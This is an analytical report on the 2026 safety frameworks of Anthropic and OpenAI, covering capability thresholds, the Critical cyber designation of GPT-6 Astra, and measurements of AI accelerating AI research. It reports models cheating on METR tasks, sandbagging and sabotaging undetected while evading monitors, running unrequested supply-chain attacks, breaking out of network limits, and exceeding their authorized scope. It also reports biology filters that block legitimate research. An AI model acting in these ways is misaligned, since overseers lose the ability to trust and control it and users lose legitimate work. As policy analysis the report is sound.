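Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next models. In July, it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and on September 1 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. Opus 5.5, released later in September, was probably below the threshold too, because Mythos 5.2 outperformed it in a comparable exercise and in November Anthropic still did not consider CB-2 crossed.

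In that exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, and 8.4 days without Opus 5.5. Both figures are far below the 40 to 95 days estimated for the older Mythos 5. They are lower because the participants worked on different problems, not because the newer models were worse. Nobody can therefore compare the June and November figures to tell how quickly Claude is approaching CB-2.

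Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic's numbers rise with each model, and the company decides whether they have risen enough. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but doubts that it will reveal a model's sudden jump in advance. In the November exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Stating a limit beforehand, such as a minimum feasibility score for the plans, would at least make it harder to change the limit after seeing the result.

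The safeguards also burden legitimate biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the first version made this switch for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

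Anthropic has since reduced blocks in biology by about 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks did nothing for safety. Biomedical research organizations can apply for access to Mythos, but they have to go through vetting to get help that the public version refuses. The policy does not limit how much useful research Anthropic may block to reduce the risk by a given amount.

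### Pausing only when competitors are behind or equally careful

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The current version separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's commitments to delay now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
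|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | At least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
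| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused may lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also blamed the lack of government action. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that policy had shifted toward "prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth".

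The argument has some merit, because if a rival sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, someone planning an attack can use that one, and withholding Claude prevents little harm. But every company can make the same argument, as Koessler and colleagues warned, and if they all do, none of them pauses. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to state the absolute risk as well, and to get approval from the board and the trust when the comparison with competitors plays a major role.

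The table also leaves out the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. Both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies, which is hard to get, so uncertainty now favors continuing. With Opus 4, by contrast, uncertainty about the model was enough to require more safeguards.

Crossing CB-2 would also not be enough to trigger the commitments to delay. The policy defines a "highly capable" model by a separate threshold for automating AI research, so a model could be very dangerous in biology without triggering either commitment if it did not speed up AI research enough. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told securities regulators in November that it had met the AI research threshold. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause in any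 other circumstances, but does not have to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects mainly that people had relied on the old promises. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but expects the change to make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He also regards the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can revise it at any time and the term "strong argument" has no fixed meaning. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make specific commitments and prefers ambitious public goals.

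The dispute continued in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticized the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to costly decisions it had made anyway, including strict biology filters and a delay in releasing Mythos. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but competitors and regulators can't use them to predict when it will do so next, which was the purpose of the old commitment.

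Calvin also objected to the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote alongside the policy, because it has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and refers to separate documents for laws such as California's SB 53. If the state can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic could break a promise made only in the policy without violating SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework.

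## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber capability

Anthropic's policy would not have required the company to stop work on a model that crossed CB-2. OpenAI has a stricter written rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and it released the model two days later.

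That sequence does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because OpenAI itself decides when a halt must begin and when it may end.

### The two levels

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is limited to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI does not state how likely such harm must be to count as unacceptable.

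| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |
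| Harm that OpenAI fears | Many more attacks of existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example through military or industrial systems |
| Required during development | Strong security, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Required before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

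Misalignment here means a model acts against its developer's intentions, even if no user asks it to. Cybersecurity is the only category in which the High level requires specific safeguards against misalignment.

The reason for having two levels is clear enough, since High capabilities would multiply familiar attacks and Critical ones would create threats without precedent. The boundary between them is much less clear because it depends on words such as "reasonably" and "many", which OpenAI does not define. The cyber levels also lack a dated baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, but for cybersecurity it refers only to "existing" bottlenecks. If attackers already use one AI model to remove a bottleneck, a new model that removes the same one might not count as removing an existing bottleneck.

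OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a given level. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on the scores, how sound the tests are, what outside experts think, and any other evidence, so a model that exceeds the score does not automatically move up. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after release.

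The safeguards are harder to judge than the capabilities. *Sufficiently minimize* could mean a one-in-ten chance of failure or one in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does promise to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a value it must reach, but it chooses these separately for each deployment, so outsiders cannot know the value beforehand.

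### Who decides, and what rivals can change

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision.

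This arrangement makes it unusually clear who is responsible, but nobody outside the company has a vote. The advisers' appointments depend on the person they advise, and only the board can overrule that person.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

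These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's commitments in one respect, because OpenAI has to remain safer than the careless company. That requirement does little good if the careless company has no safeguards, since almost any safeguard would satisfy it. The condition about overall risk could also become easy to satisfy, because each additional unsafe model adds less to a danger that already exists. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not invoke the clause. Competitors can still affect OpenAI's decisions without it, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

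### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The model had passed the chosen scores on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI considered good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level. The first test consists of professional hacking puzzles, which test isolated skills. The second asks the model to find and exploit flaws, but only in web applications. The third simulates a whole network, but with no defenders trying to stop the attack.

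OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its performance was not consistent enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. If the cutoff lay between the two scores, the test could not reliably distinguish the models.

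OpenAI chose to treat the model as High, although the framework did not require it to. After the tests, the Safety Advisory Group could have asked for more research or concluded from other evidence that the model did not reach that level. Anthropic had made a similarly cautious choice with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's decision should have left it much less discretion over the safeguards, because the framework lists what the High level requires.

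The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out one of those requirements, the safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

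Two passages are in dispute. The first is the table that defines the High level. Its column on risks describes what could happen if a model has strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without repeating that condition. The second is a table entry about long-range autonomy, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any category. That is the only condition stated in the sentence, but OpenAI can argue that the requirement applies only to autonomous models because it appears in the entry on autonomy.

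Both passages favor the critics, although OpenAI's reading explains why the first one mentions autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the requirement did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI instead gave its interpretation in the model's system card, the same document that reported how it had applied the rule.

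OpenAI could also have agreed that the requirement applied and used its autonomy tests to meet it. One argument the framework accepts as a safeguard against misalignment is that a model is incapable of causing severe harm on its own. To make that argument, OpenAI would have had to set it out in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, along with its evidence and weaknesses.

The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy might not have been strong enough. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, and it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills, but it did not require the extra safeguards even though it could not definitively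 rule out long-range autonomy either.

The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### A second framework for the law

In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework that the European Code of Practice requires. In the accompanying notice, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

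The two documents define dangerous cyber capabilities in nearly the same words, but the legal document uses Tiers 2 and 3 in place of High and Critical. Unlike the other document, it does not tie a halt in development to the higher level or list the safeguards required at each level. OpenAI promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

If California can enforce only the legal document, OpenAI could ignore the halt at Critical without violating SB 53. The Midas Project would also find it harder to make the same complaint today, because the disputed requirement appears only in the Preparedness Framework. A court might not limit enforcement to the legal document, since OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Companies have an understandable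 reason to separate promises from legal duties, because they may promise less if every ambitious sentence can lead to a penalty, but this separation may leave regulators unable to enforce the clearest limit in OpenAI's framework.

### "Cannot rule out" in August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. OpenAI was developing Astra at the time, though Astra was not involved.

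On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved acting through other software, and promised to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

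Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, which is partly right. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, so OpenAI could not carry on as before. But the framework's entry for Critical cyber capability refers to a halt, and OpenAI continued some work on Astra.

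OpenAI could defend this in two ways. It could argue that the halt applies only once a model has definitely reached the level. That would fit the framework's wording but not OpenAI's practice in February, when it treated a model as High because it could not rule out that level. Alternatively, it could argue that the new security requirements were the Critical standard, so the condition for ending the halt was already met. Under the framework, the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" such standards, but OpenAI does not have to publish them or get outside approval for them.

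OpenAI did not explain which argument it relied on. The framework therefore required a change but let OpenAI decide how much work to stop.

The company also stopped some training for reasons that had little to do with the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company later attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which was an actual break-in.

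Under the new safeguards, if a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. This part of the response does contain a proper decision rule, with a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. It also favors safety when the evidence is unclear, because the default is to pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

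### Designation and release in September

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. That result was of limited use because the model might have seen the answers in training and the threshold concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws.

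The most relevant evidence came from exercises led by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. It also found several such flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

The threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but the published examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have decided not to wait for more. Either way, the designation required judgment, and OpenAI again chose the stricter level. This counts in its favor, because it could have used the vague wording to justify a delay.

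But the designation had less effect than the word "halt" suggests. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had already restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28. By the time OpenAI was sure that the model was Critical, it had also decided that the conditions for continuing were met. Treating the model cautiously since August made this possible, much as Anthropic's early preparation had allowed it to release Claude Opus 4 without delay. Outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI set the standard for the safeguards beforehand or fitted it to the safeguards it already had.

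One published figure shows the difficulty. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework does not indicate whether 91.5% is enough. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would get past the refusals at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

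Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including programs that block dangerous conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Whether the whole system is adequate depends on how often refusals and these other protections all fail together, which a refusal rate does not measure.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially got its advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through an access program called Daybreak Blue. The framework did not require this arrangement. It allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because only trustworthy people can use its dangerous abilities, but it also allows other arguments.

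OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate users' harmless work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. As with Anthropic's biology filters, no rule limits how much harmless work the safeguards can disrupt.

### Whether Astra stays within its task

A model at the Critical level could do damage without a malicious user, so OpenAI also tested whether Astra respected limits. Its simulations, based on the Hugging Face incident, let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

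However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, sometimes carried out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested, and did so more often than Sol. Such an attack reaches its target by corrupting software that the target relies on. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that outside testing found such attacks in a minority of cases even when the task's limits were explicit.

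The two results can both be true because they come from different simulations. OpenAI modeled its test on a failure it already knew about, and a developer can reduce a known failure without removing the tendency behind it. Neither test measured how the public version behaves with all its safeguards on. The British finding is still a good reason not to treat 0% on one test as proof that the model stays within its task.

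Monitoring is supposed to catch misbehavior that alignment does not prevent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this has become harder, because Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

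This matters for the threshold because OpenAI infers capabilities from test results. Under the framework, OpenAI must find a way of testing that overcomes deliberate underperformance or else assume a cautious upper bound. The problem made little difference for Astra's cyber capability, since the model was already at the highest level. It could matter more in categories where OpenAI still has to show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI saw this behavior mainly when it asked for it, so the finding shows that Astra can underperform deliberately but not that it usually does.

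### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

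OpenAI based this decision on evidence about how GPT-6.1 behaved, not on its capability level. The original Astra had reached Critical, and OpenAI released it. GPT-6.1 was presumably at least as capable, so the levels alone would have put both models in the same class. The framework allows OpenAI to treat them differently, since a model that ignores the limits of its task makes it harder to argue that the safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. But the framework does not specify how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI must withhold it.

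Like Anthropic's costly decisions, this one doesn't help much in predicting the next decision, because nobody outside the company knows what result would have been good enough.

Another stop followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

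By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from internal use to release, and it had introduced safety cases. These changes address real gaps, but OpenAI does not appear to have written them into a revised Preparedness Framework by December 2026. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it still linked to that version when it announced that Astra had reached that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). This was probably not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. But the first Critical model came out under a framework whose detailed examples of safeguards were for the High level.

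### Twelve companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the source of G42's scores, assessed the frameworks that OpenAI and 11 other companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The criteria adapt principles from established industries, including aviation and nuclear power.

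The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures specifies both a severity and a probability, but OpenAI states only a severity. In its legal framework, OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" that seek to quantify what models can do, but the tiers contain no numbers. The company says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, yet it does not publish what probability it would consider too high. The September 2026 workshop report described existing AI thresholds as largely qualitative, which suggests that OpenAI is typical in this respect.

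A common set of criteria makes such omissions easier to find, because a reader can look for the same element in every document. A total score is less informative. If the four areas counted equally, a company with 80% for governance and 10% in each of the other areas would have the same total, 27.5%, as a company with 27.5% in all four. The first company might have excellent committees but know very little about which risks they should discuss. Changing the weights could also change how the companies rank, even if none of them changed its practices.

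The method is also limited to assessing what companies have written. This is useful under laws such as SB 53, because a regulator can hold a company only to commitments that exist. But a company can ignore a good framework, or take precautions that its framework doesn't mention. OpenAI has added monitoring, safety cases and stricter training rules since the assessment came out in December 2025, but the same criteria would give its framework the same score as long as it omits them.

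## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also cover AI that speeds up AI research. A model that helps build its successor does no direct harm, but it could bring dangerous capabilities sooner while safety research and regulation continue at the same pace as before. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design better and better successors without human input.

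To measure the speedup directly, a company would have to know how fast its research would have gone without AI. The best-known public measure, the time horizon, avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which is easier to determine.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

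METR starts with a set of software tasks and hires programmers to do them, recording how long they take. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task that took about eight hours, which was to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by writing special code for graphics chips. METR then has the model attempt the tasks and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

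P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls with task length. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long a model can keep running. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

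The horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a *k* of about 0.58, which gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, since a few faulty tasks can distort any estimate of very high reliability.

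The relevant success rate depends on how quickly someone can check the result. If a researcher can tell at once whether a program works, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the same model may save no time. A threshold stated as a time horizon would therefore have to include a success rate and the reason that rate fits the danger.

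### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

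| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success can credit the model with an ability it lacks. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

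METR considers none of the three figures robust. If a regulator had required extra safeguards above 40 hours, Sol would have been below the threshold on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. METR also believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had been able to give a usable time horizon range of 75 to 350 minutes.

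OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take a person 16 hours or longer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a typical task of that length, and METR estimates this chance from one attempt at each of the five. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or 22 percentage points. Further attempts at the same tasks would show how consistently the model solves them, but not how it would do on other tasks of that length.

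Few of the long tasks have been timed with human programmers, so METR often relies on estimates. Timing people is expensive. If ten programmers each spend 40 hours on a task, METR pays for 400 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and some of the programmers may give up. A task that takes a month would cost four times as much, and the next model might be out before the results were in.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The finding gives no upper bound, so it cannot show that the model is below a threshold of, say, 100 hours. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers would have to treat every model that reaches the limit of measurement as possibly over the threshold.

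Longer tasks would still not fully measure how much AI speeds up research, because the tasks are self-contained software work with a clear test of success. Researchers also have to decide which idea to pursue and wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and says that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies.

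### More code, somewhat more software

The easiest evidence for a company to collect is activity, such as how much code its people write. Two 2026 studies of programmers suggest that activity exaggerates the gain from AI. In one, programmers under a company mandate submitted pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. In the other, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

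A pull request is a poor unit of output, especially under a mandate. Programmers who know that managers are watching the count can split one change into three, which raises the count without adding output (an example of Goodhart's law). A release is closer to a finished product, but it may go unused.

Part of the gap between activity and releases may come from work that AI speeds up less, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. If coding takes up a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding *a* times as fast while everything else stays the same, the overall speedup is

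1 / (1 − *s* + *s* / *a*)

A rise of 180% makes *a* equal to 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time, the formula gives 1.3, or 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The example shows why a company could double or triple its output of code and still be far from doubling its pace. It does not explain the study's result, because these shares are invented and the 180% is the top of a range.

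### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out clearly specified research work while people direct it. Some of that work would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days.

The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may need. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been trivial, and a human intern needs help too. But two evaluators could disagree about whether the same record met OpenAI's goal.

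OpenAI was also the only one to judge the results. It used an AI classifier to determine whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on at least some of its tasks. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

Its other figures mostly describe activity. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers as the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

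OpenAI treats the research intern level as a target and attaches no consequence to reaching it. The company's threshold is in its Preparedness Framework, where one way to reach Critical is for AI to cause a major model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI has not published a measurement in those terms, so its announcement does not show how close the company is to the level at which its framework calls for a halt.

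### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research Claude does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI to measure the share of its research that AI does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

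These shares do not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the formula above implies that research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For the overall pace to double, the remaining work would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That may well be happening, since Claude helps with most of that work, but the index does not measure the speedup.

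Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* calls the index a prototype and reports that Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If employees have begun to document AI-led projects more thoroughly than others, the measured share could rise without any change in who does the work. This probably couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it might explain a rise from 26% to 30%.

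Anthropic's oversight figures have a different gap because they leave out the harmful actions its monitor missed. In August, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or about one in 47,000. A rate this low could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most misbehavior. To distinguish the two, Anthropic would need to estimate the monitor's miss rate, for example by planting harmful actions on purpose and counting how many it fails to block.

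Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures. It has not specified any value of the index that would trigger action.

### A doubling in the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model's developer crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

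This is much closer to the feared outcome than a count of pull requests, and it specifies a baseline. Anthropic's earlier evidence was weak. For a February 2026 risk report, the company surveyed its staff about their use of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

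People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but nobody has shown that people's judgment of them has improved.

METR then spent several months studying the question at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company provided interviews with researchers, test scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the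 acceleration.

The central estimate is right at the threshold, and the interval extends well to either side, so neither Anthropic nor a critic could use it to show whether the company was above or below a doubling. More data would narrow the interval only if the pace of progress stopped changing while METR collected the data.

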